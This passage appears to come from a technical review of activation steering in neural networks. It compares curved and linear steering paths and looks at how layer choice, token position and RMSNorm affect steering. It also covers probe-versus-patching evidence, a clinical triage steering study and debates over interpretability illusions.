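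The researchers compared the paths by adding up how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces without steering. The total was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one. For months the totals were 0.36 and 1.09, and letters and ages gave similar ratios. In a separate network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, the straight path produced a blurred car at intermediate points, while the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill.

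When the researchers instead worked backward from the desired outputs to find a path, it matched the fitted curve better for weekdays (an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line) than for ages (0.47, compared with 0.24). They searched for this path in the space where they had fitted the curve, which probably helped the match.

These results show that the route matters, but the straight and curved routes start and end at the same activations, so the straight one is enough for someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday". The curve is better at the intermediate points, which matter when the goal is a controlled partial change, or when a fixed vector stops short of the target or overshoots it. The researchers also knew the order of the days in advance. They did not test concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, for which nobody knows the shape of the curve or whether there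 is one.

Straight steering works about as well as curved steering when the curve is nearly flat. *PersonaManifold* (2026) compares straight and curved paths between personas in a language model, and for some pairs the two almost coincide. To predict whether straight steering will do about as well, it proposes dividing the distance along the curve by the straight-line distance. In the weekday example, this ratio is 1.03 from Monday to Tuesday and 1.38 from Monday to Thursday. *Curveball Steering* (2026) likewise finds that its curved method helps most where curvature is high. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the weekday experiment, also accepts in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that linear steering works when a concept lies on a straight line.

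### When steering is almost linear

The best evidence for a simple response comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make various statements, some of them typical of a narcissist or a psychopath. They pushed it toward such a persona in two ways, by steering with a difference of means and by putting up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. Their model of the result is

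log-odds of the persona's answer = aα + b + γNᵏ

where N is the number of examples and a, b, γ and k are constants fitted to the data. The steering term is linear. If a and γ are 1, b is −4 and k is 1/2, the persona's answer becomes the more likely one after 16 examples without steering, after 9 at α = 1, and after 4 at α = 2.

The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual behavior. Its predictions of how many examples would make the model switch to the persona correlated at 0.97 with the actual numbers. The formula produces this sudden change in behavior even though it contains no threshold.

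Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, and averaging would hide gates and reversals. They also restricted the main analysis to steering strengths at which the persona's answer kept getting more likely. The pattern broke down at higher strengths, and in one other model steering had no clear effect.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly straight dose-response curves for five moral concepts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each at the layer where steering worked best. A straight line fitted every curve with an R² of at least 0.90, but that is a lenient standard, since a straight line also fits the S-shaped probabilities in the opening example with an R² of 0.96. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) compared steering in chat with steering of agents and found that the response was not proportional. It warns that comparing slopes is misleading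 near a ceiling. In the opening example, raising α from 3 to 5 adds 0.46 to the probability, while raising it from 6 to 8 adds only 0.10.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) combines the two patterns in one formula. The log-odds change almost linearly for small pushes, and a second factor shrinks the effect as the activation leaves its normal range. The formula fits measured curves well, but fitting a curve after steering is easier than predicting where a new vector will stop working.

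A claim of nonlinear readout needs that kind of prediction but often lacks it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three kinds of curve from steering five traits of an AI agent. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with steering strength until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, medium strengths made performance worse, and high strengths produced a new, stable behavior. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's tendency to ask the user, and no other behavior replaced it.

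Neither the probe's accuracy nor the vector's length predicted which trait would follow which curve. The probe for risk calibration fitted its data better than the one for deference (R² of 0.795 versus 0.737), yet steering failed for risk calibration and worked for deference. A nonlinear readout could produce all three curves, but researchers who knew only that the readout was nonlinear could not have predicted which traits they could steer.

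## Layer, token position and normalization

The effect of adding a direction also depends on the layer and token position where it is added. The place where a probe works best can be a poor place to steer, because the network may not yet have put the variable into the form that later layers use, or attention may already have copied it to other token positions.

### A network that counts shapes

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer they had trained to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten per image. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches through attention, and the network computes its answer from the CLS activation after the last layer. This network counted the shapes correctly in every test image.

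The researchers made pairs of images, such as one with shapes A and B and one with A alone. They patched the activation at shape A from the two-shape image into the same place in the one-shape image. Although shape A looks identical in both images, patching in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, and patching in the opposite direction changed it from 2 to 1. By those layers, the token for shape A must carry some information about the rest of the image, and later layers must use it.

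Linear probes for the count did best in other places:

| Token and layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle layers | Low but rising | Changes it |
| Shape, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, final layers | High | Changes it |

Attention can explain this pattern. In the middle layers, attention still carries information from the shapes' tokens to CLS, so changing a shape's token affects the answer. A change to CLS itself competes with the information that attention adds later. By the final layers, the shapes' tokens hold an accurate count, but no later step passes it to CLS. Huang and Chang call this explanation preliminary, though the architecture guarantees part of it for the last layer, because no information can move from a shape's token to CLS after the last attention step.

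The contrast between probing and patching in the middle layers is probably smaller than it looks, because the probe had to choose among ten counts, while the main patching test only required changing a 1 to a 2, which takes less precise information. With more shapes, patching often moved the answer only partway. In one pair of images, one with three shapes and the other with one, patching the shared shape raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

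The researchers checked 20 pairs of images in one network. They also replaced whole activations instead of pushing along a probe's direction. The experiment therefore shows where the count matters, but not whether adding a probe's vector there would steer the network.

### Choosing a layer by probe accuracy

Probe accuracy may differ little between a language model's layers. Sadeghi and Becker found that the AUROC for truthfulness or sentiment varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three-eighths of the way through each model onward. With differences that small, the highest-scoring layer may rank first by chance.

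Where probe accuracy does vary between layers, it tracks the benefit of steering in some cases but not others. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering at each layer of several speech models. For a speaker's sex or gender in Whisper, the rank correlation between them was 0.004, and the probe did best at layer 9 while steering did best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering.

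*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied emotion in three models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and sound. The best layer for probing ranged from 29% of the way through the network to the end, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%. The paper proposes that steering needs enough information at the layer and enough layers after it.

A rule with a fitted threshold for each requirement correctly predicted that layer 20 was the best in one model. This is little evidence for the second requirement, that enough layers remain, because its fitted threshold was zero and so excluded no layers. In another model, the rule's prediction was nine layers too early.

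A push at one layer can also fade in later layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) added probe weights at a single layer, chosen because probes performed close to their best there, and the model's behavior did not change. Probes detected the push at that layer but could no longer detect it a few layers later. When the paper added the weights at a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

The paper attributes the fading to self-repair. But the added vector may have stayed in the residual stream while later probes, which have different weights, stopped detecting it. It may also have become small relative to a growing activation.

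### The logit lens as a guide

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa proposes using the logit lens instead of a trained probe to choose which layer to steer. Billa measured how often the lens ranked the correct next token first for prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, this accuracy was zero at layers 0 to 15 for all five kinds of prompt and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. A linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering the early layers with a difference-of-means vector had no effect.

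Some prompts gave the model a list to continue, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". Steering at the layer where the probe worked best raised the probability of the target answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, the probe's best layer was nearly as good for steering as the best one, with a rise of 0.113 compared with 0.130.

A nonlinear probe found the next item in a list with more than 90% accuracy from layer 5, long before the logit lens could. Billa concludes that the answer is already present in a nonlinear form. But the last item in the list determines the answer, so the probe itself may have learned to compute it.

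To compare concepts, Billa wrote sets of prompts with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia, and kept the templates and group sizes consistent. Across 23 or 24 such concepts in each of five models, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer correlated strongly with the largest steering effect (0.86 to 0.91). For the original five kinds of prompt, which differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Logit-lens accuracy may therefore be a poor predictor of steering when concepts vary as much as they usually do in practice.

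Part of the high correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are close to zero. When Billa kept only concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models, which had 9 and 12 concepts left, and stayed at 0.84 or above in the other three.

Depth also explains part of the correlation across layers between logit-lens accuracy and the effect of steering, because both increase toward the end of the network. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation over all layers was 0.78, and 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth. When Billa excluded the last layer, steering at the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy achieved at least 99.6% of the best possible effect for every kind of prompt. But always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved 79% to 100% without any measurement.

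The measure of success favors late layers. Steering counted as effective if it raised the probability of one particular next token, and near the end of the network the output matrix acts almost directly on the steered activation. Steering toward "Paris" at layer 22 made Gemma write that Big Ben is in "the heart of Paris", while steering at layer 13 did not change the text.

Steering can also fail when logit-lens accuracy is high. For odd and even numbers, the accuracy reached 0.27, but the steering vector ranked its target word below more than 13,000 other tokens and had almost no effect.

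### Adding an answer or adding a task

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern: steering worked best in early layers where the logit lens could not decode the answer. Nadaf used function vectors, which represent a task instead of an answer. To build one for naming capitals, Nadaf gave a model prompts with 15 correct examples and prompts with 15 incorrect ones, then took the difference between the mean activations at the last token. When a prompt had no examples, adding this vector to the model's activations could make the model perform the task. The study covered 12 tasks, such as plurals, antonyms and translation into Spanish, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

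In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a function vector at layer 4 produced the right capital up to 88% of the time. Without steering, the right answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. For other tasks, answers usually began to show up in the lens only after layer 22, while function vectors often worked best between layers 5 and 14.

The main table in Nadaf's *Steerable but Not Decodable* covers 72 combinations of task and model. Steering worked in 10 combinations where the answer wasn't readable with the logit lens, and failed in 3 where it was. Other tables in the paper give these counts as 14 and 2, and the abstract uses both 10 and 14. One of the 10, naming a word's category in the base Llama model, had an average steering accuracy of 8.5%, below the paper's 10% threshold. Under either count, steering and the logit lens both succeeded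 in at least 54 combinations.

Nadaf's two or three cases of decoding without steering don't imply that decodable variables can nearly always be steered. Nadaf counted an answer as decodable only if the model's own output matrix could read it, a much stricter test than a trained probe, but counted steering as successful if it worked at the best of many layers and strengths. The steering vectors also came from examples of the task, not from a probe.

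The largest gaps may partly reflect how Nadaf matched tokens. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's output. Yet even with steering, the right capital was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 7.8% of the time in the base Llama model, which is hard to reconcile with correct answers up to 88% of the time. The model may have written another word first, since Nadaf accepted an answer anywhere in the first five tokens. Or Nadaf may have checked the lens for the wrong token, since "Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are different tokens.

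Nadaf also trained nonlinear probes and gave each one a control task with shuffled labels, following Hewitt and Liang. These probes decoded the answer in five of the ten cases. The controls were essential for the task of naming an object's color, where the right color was among the probes' top ten predictions 82% to 88% of the time, but the probes did at least as well on shuffled colors.

The difference in timing probably holds despite these doubts, and it makes the two studies compatible. Billa's vector for "Paris" adds an answer, which the output matrix can use if the vector is added in a late layer and in the right form. A function vector adds something closer to an instruction to name the capital. Later layers still have to look up the capital, so the vector must be added before them. Consistent with this, when Nadaf applied the output matrix to function vectors that steered with more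 than 90% accuracy, meaningless word fragments scored highest.

Neither study added both kinds of vector at every layer of the same model, so this explanation remains an inference. If it is right, the best layer for a concept depends on whether the vector contains a result or a step toward one.

### Detecting past behavior and predicting future behavior

Token position raises a similar problem, because researchers often compute steering vectors from activations on finished responses, as Liu did with medical answers. Those activations reflect what the model has already written. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such activations also predict what a model will do next.

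The researchers studied four models that write out their reasoning before answering, and six behaviors, such as complying with a harmful request or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The same prompt often led to different outcomes. After each sentence of a response, they had the model complete the rest many times and recorded how often the behavior occurred. For one harmful request, the model complied 70% of the time when its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it began "Alright, so I need to".

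One linear probe learned to predict these probabilities from the activations at the end of every sentence. Depending on the model and the behavior, it identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Another probe, trained only on final answers, could detect a behavior that had already occurred but was much worse at predicting future behavior. The gap between the two probes narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and disappeared in the final answer.

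Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behavior differently. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe trained on final answers failed because the reasoning text looks quite different, which made its activations unfamiliar. The model could still represent both kinds of behavior along related directions. Even so, a vector computed from finished answers is a doubtful choice for changing a decision the model makes earlier.

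The researchers had the model write ten candidates for each sentence and used a nonlinear predictive probe to choose one. In a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, this could lower the rate of choosing the immediate reward from 46% to 5% or raise it to 89%. In gpt-oss-20b, it worked for three behaviors for which difference-of-means steering ruined nearly every response. The researchers did not test whether adding the predictive direction steers better. Choosing between sentences does not require later layers to respond to an added vector, so these results support the probe's predictions but not the use of its direction as a steering vector.

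### What normalization does to a push

Even a push at the right place can be too small. Most current language models rescale the activation before each attention or MLP part reads it, usually with root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm). For an activation with n numbers, the standard formula, as in *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (2025), is

RMSNorm(h) = Dh / √(‖h‖²/n + ε)

where D is a diagonal matrix with one learned factor for each number, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is negligible, the result is √n Dh/‖h‖. Doubling h leaves it unchanged, so the next part of the network reads the activation's direction but not its length.

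Let ĥ = h/‖h‖ be the direction of h. Differentiating the formula gives the Jacobian of the normalization step:

J = (√n / ‖h‖) D(I − ĥĥᵀ)

The matrix I − ĥĥᵀ removes the part of a push that is parallel to h. That part only makes the activation longer, and the normalization undoes it. The factor √n/‖h‖ then divides the perpendicular part, v⊥, by the activation's length. For a small push αv,

change in what the next part reads ≈ α(√n / ‖h‖) Dv⊥

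Adding a perpendicular steering vector of length 5 turns an activation of length 20 by 14 degrees, but turns one of length 100 by only 3 degrees. Adding a large vector also shrinks everything else in the normalized activation. The table gives the angle and, in parentheses, how much of the original activation's size remains after normalization.

| Length of perpendicular push | Activation of length 20 | Activation of length 100 |
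|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14° (97%) | 3° (over 99%) |
| 25 | 51° (62%) | 14° (97%) |
| 100 | 79° (20%) | 45° (71%) |

Normalization seldom weakens a steering vector much by removing the part parallel to the activation h. Removing that part shrinks a small push by half or more only if the vector lies within 30 degrees of h or of the opposite direction, and most pairs of vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are much closer to perpendicular. Dividing by the activation's length usually has a larger effect.

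The part of an added vector that is parallel to the activation stays in the residual stream, where it lengthens the activation without changing its direction (*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, 2026). The outputs of later layers then change the direction of the longer activation less than they otherwise would. The same rescaling by normalization contributes to the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured.

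### Longer activations in later layers

Activations tend to grow longer with depth because every layer adds to the residual stream. The sum of k perpendicular outputs of equal length is √k times as long as each one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that divides the stream by √k to keep it from growing too large.

Activation length can grow much faster. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the average length in Llama-3.2-1B rises from 9.3 at layer 0 to 942 at layer 31. That model has only 16 layers, so the paper may have counted attention and MLP parts separately. At these lengths, a perpendicular push of 9.3 would turn the activation by 45 degrees at layer 0 and about half a degree at layer 31.

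The rate of growth also depends on the architecture. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models that *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares, one design ended with 14 times the variance of another.

Comparing layers at the same α can therefore make late layers look unresponsive, especially when steering with probe weights. A difference of means grows with the activations, but probe weights shrink because smaller weights produce the same scores from larger activations. Raw probe weights added in a late layer may therefore form a vector that is very short relative to the activation.

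Vector lengths are hard to compare across models. Nadaf's function vectors averaged about 280 in length in the Gemma models and 10 to 13 in the Mistral models. Within each model, a vector's length had almost no correlation with how well it worked on new prompt templates.

### Probes trained on standardized activations

Researchers often standardize activations before training a probe. They subtract each coordinate's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with large values don't dominate the fit. The probe's weights then apply to the standardized values, so adding those weights to the original activation mixes two scales.

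Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 100, and a probe gives each standardized coordinate a weight of 1. In the original units, the probe's weights are (1, 0.01), but raising both standardized coordinates by 1 means adding (1, 100) to the activation. These two vectors are about 89 degrees apart, and the weights on the standardized coordinates, (1, 1), point in neither direction. Haufe and colleagues' conversion from a filter to a pattern gives (1, 100), so that vector is the better first choice for steering.

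Changing α can fix a push that is too short, but it cannot fix this mistake, because the vector's direction is wrong. A researcher can catch the mistake by adding the vector to some activations and checking whether the probe's score changes by the expected amount.

### Separating angle from length

Ordinary steering changes both the angle and the length of an activation, and the same α turns a short activation more than a long one. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on the original activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Scaling hardly affected accuracy, and the lengths alone gave results near chance, so for these concepts normalization removes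 little of the information that a probe uses.

For steering, they wrote each activation as

h = r(cs + √(1 − c²) u)

where r is its length, s is a steering vector of length 1, c is the cosine between h and s, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to s. They then replaced c with a target c′ and multiplied the length by β:

h′ = βr(c′s + √(1 − c′²) u)

The angle depends only on c′, and the length only on β. Aparin and Gaintseva applied this formula three-quarters of the way through each model. At a target cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer instead of keeping its original length lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the target concepts differed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths tested. They tried no increase above 20%, so the best length may be greater.

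This result is puzzling at first, because RMSNorm removes differences in length before the next part of the network. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for other information. But multiplying the whole activation by 1.2 doesn't change the proportion of the concept to everything else in it.

More concretely, the activation's length may matter because later layers add their outputs to it. If h starts out perpendicular to s, turning it toward s until their cosine is 0.7, without changing its length, shrinks its original content to 71% of its former size. Making the activation 20% longer brings that content back to 86%, so it is larger relative to what later layers add.

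Another comparison in the same study fits this explanation less well. Adding a fixed vector to every activation gave very similar results with and without restoring the original lengths afterward. Length hardly mattered here, although it mattered a great deal in the earlier comparison, which also changed only the length. The study used one layer per model and only difference-of-means vectors, so the best combination of angle and length may differ at other layers or for other kinds of vectors.

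### Weak effects and wrong-way effects

Normalization can explain why a push has little effect at one strength but the intended effect at a larger one. In the table of angles, a push of 5 turns the shorter activation by 14 degrees, but the activation of length 100 turns that far only when the push is raised to 25. But getting the intended effect at a larger α does not prove that normalization was the cause, because a threshold in later layers can produce the same result.

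It is a poor explanation for a small push that moves the output the wrong way. Dividing by a length cannot change the sign of an effect. Removing the parallel part can, but only under unusual conditions. Let m be the direction along which the next part of the network reads the normalized activation, with the learned factors in D included. If m and v have length 1, the effect of a small push is proportional to

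m · v − (m · ĥ)(v · ĥ)

The sign reverses only if the second term is larger than the first. If the readout and the steering vector each have a cosine of 0.1 with the activation, the second term is 0.01, so it can reverse only an effect that was already very weak.

A very large push can reverse the effect on the output because normalization then shrinks the rest of the activation. Suppose the output is three times the size of the original activation plus the size of the push, both measured after normalization. If the original activation has length 20, the output starts at 3. A perpendicular push of length 5 raises it to 3.15, but one of length 25 lowers it to 2.65. A smaller α removes this kind of reversal.

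Liu's steering changed many medical answers without raising accuracy, and steering with the difference of means made Gemma 2-2B-it fabricate more. Both interventions were strong enough to change the model's output, so normalization is unlikely to explain why they failed.

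## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

One failed attempt at steering is consistent with almost every explanation so far. To rule some out, a researcher has to vary the intervention's site, vector and strength separately, and know beforehand what each explanation predicts.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a favorable and an unfavorable version of the same review. "Works" means the output changes as it would if the concept had changed. Erasure here removes everything a new linear probe could decode about the concept, not just one direction. The Jacobian column gives the predicted effect of a small push.

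| Explanation | Erasure at one site; at all sites | Difference of means instead of probe | Stronger push, scaled to activation length | Other layers and positions | Jacobian | Patching the whole activation | Vector optimized for effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | No damage; no damage | No gain | No specific effect | No effect | Near zero | No effect | May work anyway |
| Wrong vector | Damage; damage | Often better | Side effects grow too | Fails at most sites | Small or wrong sign, but larger along another vector | Works | Works |
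| Weak response | Damage; damage | Slightly better | Works late | Varies | Small, right sign | Works | Works |
| Spare copies | No damage; damage | No gain | Grows slowly or not at all | Works only at several sites together | Small at each site | Little effect at one site | Weak, or works by another route |
| Nonlinear readout | Damage; damage | No steady gain | Jumps, levels off or reverses | No clear prediction | Differs between inputs or mispredicts large pushes | Works | Works on some inputs |
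| Wrong layer or token | No damage here; damage | No gain | Little effect | Works elsewhere | Near zero here | Works only elsewhere | Little effect here |
| Normalization | Damage; damage | Better only if longer | Works | Late layers need longer pushes | Small, right sign | Works | Works if long enough |

Patching the whole activation is a good first test because it requires no probe and uses values that the network produced. If patching works where the vector failed, the site is suitable, and the problem is the vector, its strength or a nonlinear response. If patching has no effect, the variable may be unused, duplicated elsewhere or more influential at another site.

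Some explanations remain hard to separate even with all seven tests. Researchers can't distinguish an unused variable from a duplicated one until they have found every copy. A weak response and a wrong vector are also hard to distinguish, because a vector can be wrong in that the network responds to it only weakly, and optimizing the vector fixes both problems. Causal probes, which use only directions that affect the output, also improve steering without showing which of the two problems was responsible.

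The Jacobian helps distinguish normalization from a threshold in later layers, because it is close to zero below a threshold, whereas normalization only makes it small. Several explanations can also hold at once, and then correcting only one may change nothing.

### The clinical triage study

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient messages and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous. The model caught 65 of these (45%), while a linear probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers report the difference between these two figures as a gap of 53 percentage points.

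That figure subtracts a detection rate (45.1%) from an AUROC (98.2%), which measure different things. The AUROC may also depend heavily on where the messages came from. A physician wrote half of them, and two-thirds of those were hazardous, compared with only 6% of the other half, which were real messages. A classifier that recognized only the source would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe also reached 96.4% at the earliest layer, where activations still mostly reflect individual words.

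The measured detection rate is probably too low. It came from a keyword search that didn't count advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider" as catching a hazard. A broader search raises the rate to 72.9%, so the model may have caught the hazard in about half of the 79 cases counted as misses.

To make a steering vector, Basu and colleagues subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for caught ones. They scaled this vector to length 1 and added it to the last token's activation at layer 23, where the probe had done best.

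| Strength | Steering vector | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 misses corrected, 5 catches lost | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| 5 | Net gain of 10 | 3 corrected, 9 lost |
| 10 | 19 corrected, 4 lost | Not run |

The best result has no control at the same strength because the researchers ran out of computing time. The comparison at strength 5 suggests that the direction mattered, though it seems to rest on one random vector. These counts also leave out the 256 harmless messages, so a vector that made the model recommend medical care more often, whatever the message, could produce the same gains.

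The study did not test whether steering along the probe's direction works. It used a steering vector that had a cosine of 0.50 with the direction separating hazardous from harmless messages. The steering vector tracks whether the model's answer was counted as catching a hazard, not whether the message contained one. If many of the answers counted as misses differed from catches only in wording, the vector may partly track wording too. The study also steered only the last token, while the probe read an average over all the prompt's tokens.

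None of the seven explanations can be ruled out. The wrong vector and the wrong token are the most obvious candidates, since the researchers steered with a different vector and at a different token than they used for decoding. There may also be spare copies, because the description of the hazard remains at earlier tokens, where later layers can still read it. Without an erasure test, it is also unclear whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

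The net gain rose from 0 to 10 to 15 as the strength increased, which fits both a weak response and normalization. Basu and colleagues do not give the strength relative to the activation's length. If that length were 100, a perpendicular push of 10 would turn the activation by only about 6 degrees. The gains show no jump or reversal, but the paper reports too few strengths to exclude a nonlinear readout.

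The method that the researchers call activation patching only adds another difference of means, at layer 22. At strength 5, it corrected 16 misses and caused 5 new ones. However, the researchers never swapped a whole activation, so they did not measure what the site could transmit.

They also fixed 20 features of a sparse autoencoder at chosen values, but no answer changed. They suggest that later layers compensated. But fixing random features changed no answers either. The method replaces the activation with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which would normally change a few answers by itself, so the edit may never have reached the model.

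These particular vectors corrected at most a quarter of the apparent misses. The researchers conclude that their results suggest fundamental limits on steering, but the results don't support that broader conclusion while so many simpler explanations remain open.

### A patch that works along an unused direction

The opposite mistake is to infer that a network uses a direction because changing the activation along it changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with three units. For an input x, the activation is

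h = (x, 0, x)

and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and replaces the activation's component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value for x = 5. This direction doesn't include the third unit. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit. The component along v differs between the two inputs because the first unit does, and patching that component affects the output by changing the second unit.

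Steering can go wrong more easily, because the added vector doesn't have to come from a difference between inputs. Adding (0, 1, 0) raises the output by 2, even though the second unit never varies on its own. This is why the table says an optimized vector may work even when the network doesn't use the variable.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone, whom the model has to name. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired answer. They wanted the patch to make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order.

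They measured how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, so the learned direction probably carries information that the model uses. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, and patching the whole activation slightly increased the right name's lead. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, the researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect.

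### Disagreement over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see the result as ordinary geometry, since activations naturally vary along null-space directions too. They also apply the null-space test to the third unit in the example, which everyone agrees the network uses. Removing the null-space part of that unit's direction leaves only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject a genuine mechanism.

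The 20% figure applies only without rescaling. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1, and they expect this to strengthen their objection. But the network's output is a single number, so only one direction lies outside the null space, and the remaining parts of the third unit and the misleading direction v both point along it. After rescaling, both therefore keep their full effect. Without rescaling, v keeps 40%, twice as much as the third unit. The test therefore cannot identify the misleading direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

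Makelov and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the distinction in their example is artificial, because a rotation of the three units turns v into the direction that carries the signal. They argued that real models are different because such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect in GPT-2, where patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the task, and that three components with this much influence would together reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that, in a second experiment on factual recall, the direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. This is a serious weakness, because a direction fitted to one pair may only produce the answer for that pair.

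The −8% result is the most convincing evidence for Makelov and colleagues' interpretation because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides a vector. The MLP's complete activation contains any information the MLP has about the order of the names, but transferring all of it did not produce the effect. The learned direction can still control the output, but that is poor evidence of how the model normally solves the task.

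### Activations the network never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that a difference of means can also work through an unnatural route. In their example, an activation has four numbers, and one unit in the next layer computes

u = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

This unit is zero for every natural input of class A or B. The difference of means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises u to 0.5 and changes the answer to A. The researcher wanted this answer, but no natural A input produces it through this unit. Adding the same vector to the other B activation in the example also changes the answer to A, but through a unit that natural A inputs do activate.

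The researchers suggest moving the altered activation back into the range of natural A activations. The answer then no longer changes, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural route caused the effect. This check is less decisive than it looks because it moves the activation to the midpoint between the two natural A activations, and the network doesn't classify that midpoint as A either.

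Grant and colleagues measured how much altered activations differed from natural ones when the alteration used a difference of means, a sparse autoencoder or a version of DAS. All three methods produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. Whether this matters depends on the claim being tested. Claims about the output are unaffected if the change lies in the null space of all later layers. But a change that activates an otherwise unused route undermines claims about how the network normally works, and it may alter behavior in contexts the researcher did not test.

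They also trained DAS with an added penalty for straying from natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty lowers the risk of unnatural routes but doesn't eliminate it, and they have no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

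For someone who only wants to control the network, a vector that reliably improves answers is useful even if it works by an unnatural route. However, its success on one set of prompts is then weaker evidence that it will work on others.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patching one learned direction often changes the output more than patching the entire activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the training objective can produce this larger effect, which researchers have taken as a sign that the direction isolates the concept well.

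Let Δ be the difference between two activations and g the gradient of the output. For a small change, patching the whole activation changes the output by g · Δ, while patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

(g · d)(d · Δ)

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The whole patch has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.207, and patching only along the direction perpendicular to that has an effect of −0.207. The two effects add up to the effect of the whole patch, so one can exceed the whole only if the other is negative. If g is (0, 1) instead, the whole patch has no effect but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is a two-dimensional example of Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

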